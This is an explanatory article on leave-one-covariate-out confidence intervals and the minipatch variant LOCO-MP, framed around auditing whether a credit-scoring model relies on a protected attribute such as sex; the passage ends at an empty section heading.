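# Leave-one-covariate-out confidence intervals as a test of whether a model relies on a named input

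## What it can mean for a model to rely on an input

Leave-one-covariate-out inference, or LOCO, measures how much an input (also called a covariate) improves a model's predictions. An analyst retrains the model without the input and calculates a confidence interval for how much worse it predicts new cases. In *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016), Lei and colleagues proposed LOCO as a way to estimate the importance of each variable without assuming that the model is correct. It also seems well suited to auditors who need to check whether a model that makes decisions about people relies on their sex, race or age, though how well it works for this depends largely on what "relies on" means.

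A regulator might ask an auditor whether a lender's scoring model relies on the applicant's sex, which is one of its input columns. In a real case from July 2015, the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused a loan to a Finnish man in his thirties. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, he had no payment defaults on record, and his score came from factors such as his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have met the company's criteria if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. In 2018 a Finnish tribunal ordered the company to stop this practice, under threat of a €100,000 fine. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, quotes Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman as saying that other creditors used similar scoring.

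In the United States, the auditor would more often face a model with no such column, because lenders there generally may not collect protected characteristics. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of one online lending platform, had to infer applicants' race and gender from their names. Age is a partial exception, because the CFPB, the federal regulator of consumer finance, allows some credit systems to use it in scoring.

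### Three questions

The auditor's brief contains at least three questions, and some notation helps to keep them apart. Let W be the named input, whose use the auditor is checking (here, sex). Let Z be the other inputs, and Y the outcome the lender wants to predict, such as whether a borrower repays. The deployed model is the fixed, already trained model that makes the decisions.

- The output question: if someone alters W and leaves Z alone, does the deployed model's prediction move? The distance it moves is the output change.
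- The retraining question: if the lender ran the same training procedure without the W column, would the resulting model predict worse? This compares a full model, trained with every input, with a reduced model, trained without W.
- The information question: does W add anything about Y that Z does not already carry? This is a question about borrowers and their outcomes, and no trained model comes into it.

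*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives each of these its own definition of an irrelevant input, and two of its examples show that the answers can differ.

Suppose W and Z are exact copies of each other, Y equals both, and the deployed model predicts ½W + ½Z. Changing W from 0 to 2 while Z stays at 0 moves the prediction from 0 to 1, so the model's output depends on W. But W adds no information, since Z already determines Y. Retraining without W doesn't reduce accuracy, because the procedure can put all the weight on Z and still predict perfectly. No real case has W = 2 and Z = 0, but the weight on W would still affect the prediction for any applicant whose two columns disagreed.

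The other example shows that a retrained model can get worse without an input even when that input adds no information. Let Z be spread evenly between −1 and 1, let W be Z², and let Y equal W. Z determines W, so W adds no information about Y beyond what Z provides. Now suppose the training procedure is linear, meaning that it can only produce weighted sums of the inputs plus a constant. With W in the data, the model predicts Y perfectly. Without W, the best straight line through the symmetrical curve is flat, so the retrained model predicts ⅓ for every case and has an average squared error of 4/45, or about 0.09. This error comes entirely from the limits of the linear procedure, since one that could square its inputs would still predict Y perfectly from Z.

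A model can also ignore an informative column. The lasso fits a linear model with a penalty that sets many weights to exactly zero. As *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) explains, it tends to pick a few features from a correlated group and drop the rest. If W adds a little to the information in Z, but too little to overcome the penalty, W gets a weight of zero. Changing W then never changes the deployed model's output, and retraining without W under the same penalty gives the same model. An auditor who looked only at the output or at retraining would miss that W helps to predict Y.

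In the Finnish case, the evidence was about the output question. The tribunal knew that a different value in the gender column would have changed the decision. Predictive accuracy is a separate question, because the score might have predicted defaults at least as well without that column.

### Loss, held-out data and chance

A loss measures how badly a model predicts, with larger mistakes giving larger numbers. It might be the squared difference between prediction and outcome, the absolute difference, or, for a yes-or-no prediction, 1 for wrong and 0 for right. A model's average loss on its training cases makes it look more accurate than it is, because training fits the quirks of those cases as well as patterns that will recur. Analysts therefore keep some cases, called held-out data, out of training and use them only to measure loss. The excess error on a held-out case is the loss of the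 reduced model, which lacks W, minus the loss of the full model. If the excess error is positive on average, having W improved the predictions.

Held-out data are only a sample. If a lender's model gets 120 of 1,000 held-out cases wrong, its estimated error rate is 12%, but another 1,000 applicants would have given a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval puts a range around the estimate, here roughly 10% to 14%. The method produces a range that contains the true long-run rate for about 95 of every 100 samples, but nobody can tell by looking at a single interval whether it contains the true rate. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many cases.

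A hypothesis test uses much the same arithmetic to decide whether to reject a null hypothesis, such as the claim that the model is wrong at least 15% of the time. The analyst rejects it if results at least as extreme as those observed would be rare when the hypothesis is true. If the true error rate were 15%, less than 1% of samples would contain 120 or fewer errors, so the analyst rejects the hypothesis.

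Rejecting a null hypothesis is evidence against it, but failing to reject it does not establish it, because a test with a small enough sample fails to reject almost any null hypothesis. An auditor who finds no statistically significant effect of sex therefore cannot conclude from that result alone that sex has no effect.

### Correlation, dependence and proxies

Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line together. It does not measure other patterns. Raskutti and colleagues point out that if X has a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero and Y = X², then X determines Y exactly, but their correlation is zero. Dependence is a broader notion, in which two quantities are dependent if knowing one changes the probabilities of the other's values.

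Whether an input helps predict an outcome also depends on what else is known. Suppose two yes-or-no attributes are as random as separate coin flips, and borrowers default exactly when they have one attribute but not the other. Neither attribute alone helps predict default, but together they predict it perfectly. By contrast, if two inputs are exact copies, each can be an excellent predictor alone but adds nothing once the other is known. The information question is about conditional dependence, meaning whether W still changes the odds for Y once Z is known.

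Dependence among the inputs also makes proxies possible. A proxy is an input, or a combination of inputs, that carries information about a protected attribute. *Fair lending needs explainable models for responsible recommendation* (2018) gives two examples from credit scoring. Zip code correlates strongly with race, and length of credit history correlates with age. Some proxies do not belong in a model at all. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) uses the example of hair length, which correlates with gender in many cultures and is unlikely to affect loan repayment. Other proxies are harder to judge, such as zip code, which the same paper treats as a sensible input for pricing flood insurance but a suspect one for university admissions.

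Raskutti and colleagues define a proxy more narrowly, as an input with information about the protected attribute that none of the other inputs carries. If two columns reveal an applicant's sex equally well, neither counts as a proxy under this definition, because each is redundant given the other. The wider definition is therefore safer for an audit.

### Fitted-model importance and population importance

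Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, distinguish several questions about an input such as age: how much it matters in the process that generated the data, how much it affected a particular trained model's prediction, and how the outcome would have changed if Mary had been five years younger. The last question is causal, and changing the number in the age column does not answer it, because a younger Mary would probably have had a shorter credit history too.

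With causation set aside, two notions remain. Population importance is how much an input adds to the best possible prediction in the population; fitted-model importance is how much it matters to particular trained models. Some papers call them intrinsic and extrinsic importance. Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, write both as the same subtraction: average loss without the input, minus average loss with it. For population importance the two losses belong to the best predictors that could exist with and without the input. For fitted-model importance they belong to two models that somebody actually trained. When the loss is squared error, an exact identity connects them:

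fitted-model importance = population importance + shortfall of the reduced model − shortfall of the full model

A model's shortfall is the average squared gap between its predictions and the best possible predictions from the same inputs. Suppose removing W would raise the best predictor's error by 0.05, the full model has a shortfall of 0.04, and the reduced model, which has less to learn, has a shortfall of only 0.01. Comparing the trained models then gives an importance of 0.02, less than half of W's population importance. In the example where W is Z², the comparison instead overstates W's population importance, which is zero. The full model has no shortfall, so the reduced model's shortfall of 4/45 is the entire fitted-model importance.

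Population importance is never negative, because the best predictor can ignore a useless column. Fitted-model importance can be negative when the extra column mostly gives the training procedure more noise to fit. Zhao and Williamson prove that the two agree in large samples if the models trained with and without the column both approach the best possible predictors for their inputs fast enough. An inflexible training procedure may never approach them.

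Population importance comes close to answering the information question, but how close depends on the loss. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) proves that if the best possible predictor gets worse without W, then W adds information about Y given the other inputs. This holds for squared error and for cross-entropy, a loss for predicted probabilities that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The converse holds in general only for cross-entropy. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average outcome given the inputs, so an input that makes outcomes more variable without shifting their average has zero importance. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, the converse also holds for squared error, because the average is the probability of default, which determines the whole distribution.

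Sources differ on whether LOCO measures a population quantity or fitted-model importance. Raskutti and colleagues define its target in terms of the best predictors within a class of models, which is a population quantity. But the confidence interval that Lei and colleagues built describes the two models fitted to one particular set of training data, which is fitted-model importance. Allen (2025), in *Inference for Interpretable Machine Learning*, also classifies LOCO as fitted-model importance, and puts that concept in plain language as "How does my specific ML model use feature j to make predictions?"

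An auditor could easily mistake that for the output question, which LOCO does not settle. The lender never deployed the reduced model. In the example of the exact copies, the deployed model puts half its weight on W, yet the full and reduced models predict equally well. So an importance can describe trained models without showing how the deployed one responds to its inputs.

### A two-input example

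Much of the argument over LOCO fits into a model with just two inputs, a cut-down version of one that Verdinelli and Wasserman use. W and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). Their correlation is ρ, and the outcome is

Y = βW + γZ + ε,

where ε is noise with mean 0 and variance 1, independent of both inputs. Y is now a number, say the amount that a borrower pays back on some suitable scale, instead of a yes or no. A sex column coded −1 and 1, with equal numbers of men and women, would do for W, and income could stand in for Z.

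The coefficient β is the change in the expected outcome when W increases by one unit and Z stays fixed, and γ is the corresponding change for Z. The correlation ρ measures how well Z serves as a proxy for W. When ρ = 0, W and Z have no linear relation, and when ρ = 1, the two columns are identical.

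## How leave-one-covariate-out intervals are built and what they guarantee

In the two-input example, β is known because the example fixes it. A real auditor has only past cases and, with luck, the lender's training code. The procedure in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* needs nothing else:

1. Split the past cases at random into two halves.
2. Train the full model on the first half, with every input.
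3. Delete the W column from that half and run the same training procedure again, which gives the reduced model.
4. For each case in the second half, calculate the excess error. Lei and colleagues used absolute errors: Δ = |Y − reduced model's prediction| − |Y − full model's prediction|.
5. Calculate a confidence interval for the mean or the median of these excess errors.

Suppose a borrower pays back 10. If the full model predicted 9 and the reduced model predicted 7, their errors are 1 and 3, so Δ = 3 − 1 = 2.

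Step 3 has to repeat the whole procedure, including any stage that chooses columns. Rinaldo, Wasserman and colleagues (2018) build this into their definition of importance in *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference*. If the procedure keeps the 20 most promising columns, the second run keeps 20 of the columns left after the covariate is removed, and these may differ a good deal from the first 20.

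Because the second half of the data was not used in training, the excess errors on it are independent draws from a single distribution once the two models are fixed. This holds whether the models are straight lines or neural networks. The remaining task is to estimate the centre of that distribution from the draws.

### An interval for the mean

Let m be the number of held-out cases, Δ̄ the average of their excess errors and s the standard deviation. The 95% interval for the mean is

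Δ̄ ± 1.96 × s/√m.

Suppose 1,000 held-out cases have an average excess error of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The interval then runs from about 0.005 to 0.055. The auditor can also run a one-sided test of the null hypothesis that the mean is zero or less, meaning that W doesn't improve the full model's predictions on average. Here √m × Δ̄/s is 2.37, which exceeds the 5% threshold of 1.645, so the auditor rejects the null hypothesis.

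The value 1.96 comes from the bell curve, which averages follow only approximately. The approximation improves as m grows, and it doesn't depend on the number of inputs, because each case contributes one number to the average however many inputs it has. But it can fail badly when rare cases account for most of the mean excess error. Suppose the excess error is within 0.1 of zero in 999 cases out of 1,000, spread evenly around zero, and is 1,000 in the remaining case. The true mean is 1. About 90% of samples of 100 cases contain none of the rare ones, and their intervals are too close to zero to include 1. A nominal 95% interval would therefore contain the true mean in only about 10% of samples.

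The intervals may also be unreliable when W hardly matters. The two models then predict nearly the same thing, so the excess errors have almost no variance and the bell curve may describe their average poorly. To prove a general result, Rinaldo and colleagues assumed bounded data, capped the predictions, and added a small random number to each excess error so that the variance could not vanish. The added noise makes the intervals slightly wider. With these changes, their coverage approaches the nominal level for every training procedure and every distribution on the bounded range.

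It is less clear how quickly this happens. For k inputs and m held-out cases, the bound on the shortfall in coverage contains the factor ((log mk)⁷/m)^(1/6). With 1,000 held-out cases and one input, this factor is about 3, and it is then multiplied by an unspecified constant. The theorem therefore guarantees good coverage with enough held-out cases, but gives no usable figure for an audit of ordinary size. For a single input, the classical Berry–Esseen theorem gives a better bound, with an error that shrinks like 1/√m, provided that the variance stays away from zero and extreme values are not too common.

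### An interval for the median

The confidence interval for the median excess error needs no approximation. With 100 excess errors sorted from smallest to largest, the interval runs from the 40th to the 61st. If the distribution is continuous, each error falls below the true median with probability one half, like a fair coin toss. The interval misses the median only if fewer than 40 errors fall below it or fewer than 40 fall above it. That happens about 3.5% of the time, so the interval covers the median about 96.5% of the time, whatever the shape of the distribution. Ties can raise the coverage but not lower it.

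Rinaldo and colleagues give a formula for the two positions, m/2 ± √((m/2) log(2/α)) rounded inwards, where m is the number of cases and α is the permitted error rate, such as 0.05. They prove that it is valid for every sample size and every distribution. For 100 cases at 95%, the interval runs from the 37th value to the 63rd and covers the median about 99% of the time, so calculating the positions directly from coin-toss probabilities gives a narrower interval.

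The matching test is the sign test, which counts only how many excess errors are positive. With 100 cases, 59 or more positive excess errors are enough to reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that the median excess error is zero or less.

A valid interval may still be too wide to be useful. If half of all cases have an excess error of zero or less and the other half have one of at least 1, every number from 0 to 1 is a median, so more data will not shrink the interval. When the median is unique and enough cases lie near it, the width falls roughly in proportion to 1/√m.

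Lei and colleagues also offer the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the excess errors by absolute size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. This can be more sensitive than counting signs, but it is a valid test of the median only if the distribution is symmetric. Suppose an input matters a great deal to a minority of applicants, so that 60% of excess errors are around −0.01 and 40% are around 0.5. In a sample of 100 with those proportions, the positive values take the top 40 ranks, which add up to 3,220. Under the null hypothesis, the expected total is 2,525, and the probability of a total this high is below 1%. The test therefore rejects the hypothesis that the median is zero or less, although the median is around −0.01.

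### Mean or median

The mean and median excess error can differ greatly for the same input. In the two-input example, let W be sex, coded −1 and 1 and uncorrelated with Z, and let the noise ε be bell-shaped. Suppose also that β is positive and both models have learned their coefficients perfectly. The full model's error is |ε|, and the reduced model's error is |ε + βW|. In half of all cases, the noise has the same sign as W, and the reduced model's error is larger by exactly β. In the other half, it is either larger by less than β or smaller than the full model's error. The median excess error is therefore β. The mean is much lower because many of the increases and decreases in error cancel. With β = 0.5, the median is 0.5 and the mean is about 0.1.

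In the talk *LOCO*, Tibshirani (2018), who co-invented the method, lists the lack of an intuitive scale among its drawbacks and suggests dividing the importance by a measure of how much the outcome varies. That helps with units, but the auditor still has to choose between the mean and the median.

The mean and median loss differences can even have opposite signs. The documentation for mlr-org's R package xplainfi includes an example with an input that has no effect on the outcome. The importance method used there replaces the input with simulated values instead of retraining the model, but it also produces one loss difference per case. The mean of the 2,000 differences is −0.0009, yet 1,094 of them are positive. The p-value is about 0.00003 for the sign test, 0.23 for the Wilcoxon test, and 0.056 for the t-test, which tests the mean. None of these p-values is exact, because the models came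 from five rounds of cross-validation. Still, an auditor who ran only the sign test would report strong evidence that the model relies on an input with no effect on the outcome.

Software packages make this choice differently by default. Version 1.1.0 of xplainfi (mlr-org, February 2026) defaults to the median and the Wilcoxon test. In Python, hidimstat's *loco_importance* uses squared error and a t-test, so it tests the mean. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) also defines LOCO as an average, whatever the loss. According to the package manual on RDocumentation, Lei and colleagues proposed their method for absolute error, the median and a single split, and departing from these may void the guarantee. A finding of "significant LOCO importance" is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor names the loss, the summary and the test.

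### Decisions that are simply right or wrong

The median is a poor measure of reliance when the auditor scores yes-or-no decisions as right or wrong. The excess error is then 1 if only the reduced model is wrong, −1 if only the full model is wrong, and 0 otherwise, so the median is 0 whenever the two models disagree on fewer than half the cases.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 held-out applicants, 80 get a wrong decision only from the reduced model and 20 only from the full model. Dropping W raises the error rate by 6 percentage points, which a lender would notice. The median excess error is still 0, with an interval from 0 to 0. The interval for the mean runs from about 4.1 to 7.9 percentage points.

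An auditor who wants an exact test can use McNemar's test, a standard way to compare two classifiers on the same cases. It sets aside the 900 unchanged cases. If dropping W made no difference to the error rate, the other 100 would split evenly on average, like coin tosses, and the threshold of 59 from the sign test would apply. Here the reduced model does worse on 80 of them.

The excess error always lies between −1 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for averages of bounded quantities, also gives an interval for the mean that holds at every sample size. That interval runs from −2.6 to 14.6 percentage points. It is more than four times as wide as the approximate interval and includes zero.

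Scoring the predicted probabilities instead of the decisions lets the excess errors take more than three values, so their median is no longer stuck at 0. The median is still a poor measure of effects on a minority. If W matters greatly for one applicant in five and not at all for the rest, the median will be near zero.

### Several inputs, and the evidence from simulations

An auditor who tests sex, race and age has three chances of a false alarm. Lei and colleagues suggest dividing the permitted error rate by the number of inputs tested, so for 95% confidence that all three intervals are right, each needs a level of about 98.3%. An audit of a single input, named in advance, needs no correction. If the auditor uses the first half of the data to choose which inputs to test, they divide only by the number chosen, because the second half wasn't used to make the choice. The xplainfi package applies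 no correction by default.

Lei and colleagues tried this on simulated data with 200 cases and 500 inputs, only five of which affected the outcome. The lasso, trained on 100 cases, selected 17 inputs: the five real ones and 12 irrelevant ones. They retrained it without each of the 17 in turn and used the other 100 cases to calculate a Wilcoxon interval of about 99.4% for each, which gives 90% confidence overall. The intervals for the five real inputs were well above zero, and the other 12 were around zero.

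This result is encouraging, but it comes from an easy case. The inputs were independent of each other, and both the true relation and the learning procedure were linear. Tibshirani's talk includes a similar experiment with other procedures, and the results vary. For a random forest, which averages many decision trees, only three of the plotted inputs are among the five real ones. Tibshirani accepts that the findings depend on the procedure and on how the analyst divides the data between training and testing.

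Rinaldo and colleagues checked how often the intervals cover their target. In one setting, only a few of the 50 inputs affected the outcome, through three linear terms, a quadratic term and a cubic term, so the linear model they fitted was wrong. The noise was also heavy-tailed. Even in small samples, coverage for the mean excess error was accurate, whereas intervals for a more traditional target, the coefficients of the best linear approximation, covered it only 80 to 90% of the time, against a nominal 95%.

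Splitting the data produces weaker models, because each trains on half of it. Rinaldo and colleagues call this a trade-off between inference and prediction. An auditor's interval therefore describes what W adds to models trained on half the lender's records, and it could miss a small contribution that takes a lot of data to learn.

### Intervals for a single case

Lei and colleagues also built a local version, which gives a range for the excess error of one new case. It starts with conformal prediction, which puts a range around a single outcome. In the simplest form, the analyst sorts the full model's absolute errors on 100 held-out cases and takes the 91st smallest, d. A new case's error is equally likely to take any of the 101 ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than d. The range for the outcome is the full model's prediction plus or minus d.

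The analyst then calculates the excess error for every outcome in that range. Suppose the full model predicts 10, the reduced model predicts 12, and d is 3, so the outcome could be anywhere from 7 to 13. The excess error is 2 for outcomes up to 10 and −2 for outcomes from 12 upwards, so it ranges from −2 to 2, and the analyst can't tell whether W helped. If d were 0.8, the excess error would range from 0.4 to 2, and W would have helped. In general, the range lies above zero only where the two predictions differ by more than twice d.

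This condition is hard to meet when outcomes are noisy. Lei and colleagues give an illustration with 1,000 cases and six inputs, three of which affect the outcome. Many ranges for those three lay wholly above zero, and all the ranges for the other three contained zero. The stated noise has a standard deviation of 1, which would make d at least 1.6 and require the predictions to differ by about 3.3. No input in the illustration has an effect larger than 1, so the plots probably come from less noisy data.

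The local guarantee holds at every sample size. It also covers all inputs at once without a correction for multiple comparisons, because whenever the outcome falls inside its range, every input's excess error falls inside its own range too. But the 90% coverage is an average over cases. If half the cases are men and half are women, coverage could be 99% for men and 81% for women, so an auditor cannot apply the 90% figure to a particular applicant or group.

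### What "distribution-free" covers

Lei and colleagues call an interval "distribution-free" if its coverage holds at every sample size, assuming only independent draws from one distribution. The median interval built from sorted values meets this standard. The Wilcoxon interval also requires the distribution to be symmetric, and the normal interval for the mean has only approximate coverage.

Even the assumption that the data are independent draws from one distribution is a strong one in lending. Loans from five years ago may not resemble today's, and a lender observes repayment only for its borrowers. An interval calculated from those records applies to past borrowers, who may differ from current applicants.

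The guarantee also holds when the models are poor. In the earlier example, borrowers default if and only if they have exactly one of two attributes. A linear procedure can't use either attribute, so removing one barely changes its predictions. The interval will be around zero and still valid, even though the two attributes together determine who defaults.

Both the mean and the median interval concern the two models trained on this particular half of the data. Tibshirani distinguishes this conditional target from a more general one, which is how much the input matters to the training procedure across all the training samples it might have received.

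Suppose a lasso with a fixed penalty keeps W in six of ten possible training halves and drops it in the other four. When it drops W, the full and reduced models are identical, so every excess error is zero. An auditor who draws one of those four halves gets an interval from 0 to 0. This interval is correct for that pair of models, even though the procedure uses W in most training halves.

The conditional target is the right one for some purposes. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, point out that someone about to deploy a model may care about that particular model, whereas a researcher proposing a new method cares about the procedure. In the standard leave-one-covariate-out procedure, neither model is the one the lender uses. But if the auditor has the lender's training data and enough fresh cases, the deployed model can serve as the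 full model, and the interval then measures how much worse the model retrained without the input predicts.

### Whether the general target is within reach

Each split gives an interval for a different pair of models, so repeating the split many times is not a simple remedy. Tibshirani describes combining these intervals as an unresolved problem, as do Rinaldo and colleagues. In his talk, Tibshirani also lists distribution-free inference for the general target as an open problem, and mentions a 2017 method by Markovic, Xia and Taylor that handles this target only under further assumptions.

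The main result since then is negative. Luo and Barber considered tests that may run two training procedures as often as they like, on real or invented data, but cannot inspect their code. Suppose that such a test must keep its false-alarm rate at α for every pair of procedures and every distribution. Its power, the probability that it detects a real difference, is then at most about

α × (1 + δ/δ_max)^(N/n).

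Here N is the number of cases available, n is the number used for training, δ is the true average advantage of one procedure over the other, and δ_max is the largest gap possible between any two models. If half the cases are used for training, N/n is 2, and a test at the 5% level has at most about a 20% chance of detecting even the largest possible advantage. If the advantage is a twentieth of the maximum, that limit falls to 5.5%, barely above the false-alarm rate, and it reaches 80% only when the auditor has about 57 times as many cases as the procedure trains on.

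LOCO's full and reduced procedures are one such pair. The theorem covers average differences in loss, or how often one model beats the other. Tibshirani asked about the median, so the theorem does not settle that question, but it leaves little hope of a positive answer without assumptions. Luo and Barber also show that it doesn't help to assume the procedures are stable, meaning that removing one training case hardly changes the loss, unless they are so stable that the trained models barely vary from sample to sample. In that case, a single split is enough. Whether some other mild assumption would work is still open.

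Cross-validation, in which each part of the data is held out in turn, can also give unreliable intervals for the difference between two models. The intervals usually target the average performance of the models trained in each round. In *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025) prove this for two lassos with slightly different penalties, using data from a linear model with independent, bell-shaped inputs. The intervals for the difference in performance can contain the true value far too rarely at any sample size, even though cross-validation gives accurate intervals for each lasso alone.

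The failure arises because the two lassos converge on the same predictions. As they do, the case-to-case variation in the difference between their losses shrinks faster than the effect of swapping one training case for another. A full and a reduced model also converge when W adds nothing, so Bayle and colleagues' result suggests that LOCO could fail in the same way, although their theorem covers a change of penalty, not the removal of a column.

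According to the mlr-org documentation, inference from case-by-case differences is guaranteed to be valid only with a single split. Repeated splits can make the uncertainty look much too small. In the documentation's example, which uses 15 overlapping splits and a score based on shuffling an input, a standard correction for the overlap nearly triples the standard error for the strongest input, and the documentation describes even the corrected intervals as imperfect. Ensembles of models trained on small random subsets also avoid the single split, but they require their own assumptions.

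## Intervals for ensembles without splitting the data or retraining

Splitting the data makes a LOCO interval easy to justify, but it weakens the models and widens the interval. With 500 of 1,000 past cases held out, the interval is about 40% wider than it would be with all 1,000. Retraining takes computing time because every input under test needs its own reduced model. An auditor testing one named input trains only two models, but a biologist testing 200 candidate genes trains 201.

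Gan, Zheng and Allen (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Confidence Intervals for Feature Importance*, avoid both costs with a method called LOCO-MP. It trains many small models, each on a "minipatch", which is a random subset of the cases and a random subset of the inputs. The predictor is the average of the small models. The procedure is:

1. Draw K minipatches, each with n of the N cases and c of the C inputs, and train a small model on each. Any learning procedure will do.
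2. For case i, average the predictions of all the small models trained without that case. This is the full prediction, Fᵢ.
3. Average again, using only the small models trained without case i and without W. This is the reduced prediction, Rᵢ.
4. Calculate the excess error, Δᵢ = |Yᵢ − Rᵢ| − |Yᵢ − Fᵢ|.
5. Do this for all N cases and calculate the interval for the mean as before, Δ̄ ± 1.96 × s/√N.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 cases with 20 inputs each, and trains a small model on each of 10,000 minipatches of 30 cases and 5 inputs. About 9,700 of the models train without a given borrower's case, and about 7,275 of those also lack W. If those 7,275 predict 8 on average and the other 2,425 predict 9.6, the full prediction is 8.4 and the reduced prediction is 8. If the borrower pays back 10, the reduced prediction is off by 2 and the full prediction by 1.6, so the excess error is 0.4. Every case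 is used for both training and measurement, and testing another input only requires averaging the existing models' predictions again.

### Why stability can replace independence

The excess errors were independent on held-out data, but here they are not, because every case helps to train the small models that predict the other cases. The standard results for averages of independent values don't apply, and neither do those for time series, which assume that dependence fades with distance. Gan and colleagues instead use a theorem that Bayle and colleagues proved in 2020 for cross-validation errors. It requires stability, meaning that no single training case has much effect on the predictions.

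Minipatches provide this almost automatically. Each case appears in only a fraction n/N of them. If the predictions of any two small models differ by at most B, replacing one training case changes the average prediction by at most about B × n/N. Each excess error is then a function of its own case plus a small remainder, and these functions are independent across cases. The interval works if the remainders are small compared with the standard error, σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the excess error after averaging over possible training data.

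Besides independent draws and a condition that stops a few extreme cases from dominating, the coverage theorem makes four assumptions:

- Changing a prediction by some amount changes the error by at most L times that amount. This is called a Lipschitz condition. Absolute error meets it with L = 1, but Zhao and Williamson note that squared error meets it only when outcomes and predictions stay within a bounded range.
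- For any given case, the predictions of two small models differ by at most B.
- Each minipatch leaves out a fixed share of the cases and inputs, and n grows more slowly than σ√N/(LB).
- K is much larger than (L²B²N/σ² + LB√N/σ + 1) × log N, so that the luck of the draw hardly matters.

These limits are hard to meet at ordinary sample sizes. With 1,000 cases, L = B = 1 and σ = 0.4, n should be well below 13 and K well above 44,000. The conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so the method may still work when they are not met.

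The conditions also become harder to meet as σ shrinks, which happens when W hardly matters. Gan and colleagues widen the interval by adding at least a constant times LBn(log N)/N to the standard error, so that the guarantee no longer depends on σ. But their experiments set the constant to 0.000005, which adds only about 0.0000014 to the standard error when L = B = 1, n = 22 and there are 500 cases. The good coverage in those experiments is therefore mostly an empirical finding.

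Using the interval as a test requires a further assumption, because the importance it estimates depends on the same data as the interval, and the 95% coverage is an average over data sets. The interval could be wrong more than 5% of the time among data sets where the importance is zero or less. Gan and colleagues get a valid test of the average importance across training samples by assuming that the importance barely varies from one sample to the next. Their test doesn't contradict Luo and Barber's negative result, which concerns tests that must work for every training procedure.

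### What the ensemble's score measures

Let r = c/C be the share of inputs in each minipatch, and let A be the average prediction of the small models that had W. With enough minipatches, the full prediction is a mixture:

F = (1 − r) × R + r × A

Having W therefore changes the prediction by only r × (A − R). In most of the simulations by Gan and colleagues, each minipatch had 14 of 200 inputs, so r was 7%. Small minipatches produce small scores and narrow intervals, even for an input that would matter a great deal to a model trained on every column, so a narrow interval alone doesn't show that a method is more informative.

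The score also depends on how useful the other inputs are. For a linear relation with independent inputs of variance 1, squared error and small r, Gan and colleagues show that it is roughly

2r × (β² − the average squared coefficient of the other inputs).

An irrelevant input gets a negative score because leaving it out makes room for more useful ones. But an input with a real effect that is weaker than average also gets a negative score.

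The two-input example shows this when ρ = 0, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and each small model gets one column. Each small model learns to predict either 0.5W or Z, so the full prediction averages to 0.25W + 0.5Z, and its squared error exceeds the noise by 0.3125. The reduced prediction is Z, whose squared error exceeds the noise by 0.25. The importance of W is therefore −0.0625, although W affects the outcome. Ordinary retraining with least squares would give +0.25. An auditor could be wrong to read a negative LOCO-MP score as meaning that the input doesn't matter.

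Correlation can cause the opposite mistake. When W and another input are near-copies, many small models contain one without the other, so each gets a chance to show its predictive value. Gan and colleagues prove that, for linear models and small r, the scores of both inputs then approach roughly

2r × ((β₁ + β₂)² − the average squared coefficient of the rest).

W's score depends only on the sum β₁ + β₂, so it is equally high whether W has all of the effect or none of it. Gan and colleagues consider this reasonable for finding useful predictors, but acknowledge that it can produce false alarms in a test of whether W adds information. In their simulations, an irrelevant input with a correlation of 0.5 to a useful one was significant more often than the permitted 10%.

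### Coverage, power and speed

Gan and colleagues simulated data with 200 inputs and between 250 and 2,000 cases, using 10,000 minipatches. Over 50 repetitions, their 90% intervals for an irrelevant input covered the target about 90% of the time. When the inputs were independent, the corresponding test had a false-alarm rate of at most 10%.

They also tested all 200 inputs at once, correcting for multiple tests, and calculated each method's F1 score, which is 1 if the method flags exactly the inputs that matter and 0 if it flags none of them. The table shows results for 500 cases and a linear model with independent inputs. In the rows marked "trees", the minipatches used single decision trees and the split-sample method used a random forest.

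| Task and learner | F1, minipatches | F1, split sample | Seconds, minipatches | Seconds, split sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, trees | 0.93 | 0.00 | 24 | 739 |
| Regression, ridge | 0.93 | 0.89 | 21 | 24 |
| Classification, trees | 0.84 | 0.02 | 38 | 115 |
| Classification, ridge | 0.90 | 0.30 | 39 | 199 |

The gain in power is large for classification and trees, and small for ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks its coefficients. On nonlinear regression data, though, the split-sample method did slightly better with trees, at 0.73 against 0.68. The speed advantage mostly disappears when an auditor tests a single input, which requires only two of the 201 forests. Those two would take about 7 seconds if every forest took equally long.

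Gan and colleagues also tried both methods on real data. The split-sample method found almost every input significant in a dataset of 1,599 wines with 11 inputs, and none significant in a heart disease study of 462 patients. LOCO-MP gave narrower intervals, and the inputs it picked out were consistent with earlier studies.

Zhao and Williamson tested the method independently and got less favourable results. They simulated 1,000 cases with 60 inputs, two of which mattered, and compared nominal 95% intervals with a fixed reference value for each learner. Coverage was about 92% when the small models were correctly specified logistic regressions, 87% for linear models, and at most 11% for random forests. The reference value ignores variation between training samples, so these figures are only a rough guide to coverage. The setup was also far from what the theory requires. Each minipatch held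 800 of the 1,000 cases and 80% of the inputs. With only 500 minipatches, about 100 small models contributed to each full prediction and about 20 to each reduced one. The result is still a warning to auditors, who could not tell from the method's output that the minipatches were too large or too few.

### Sampling useful inputs more often

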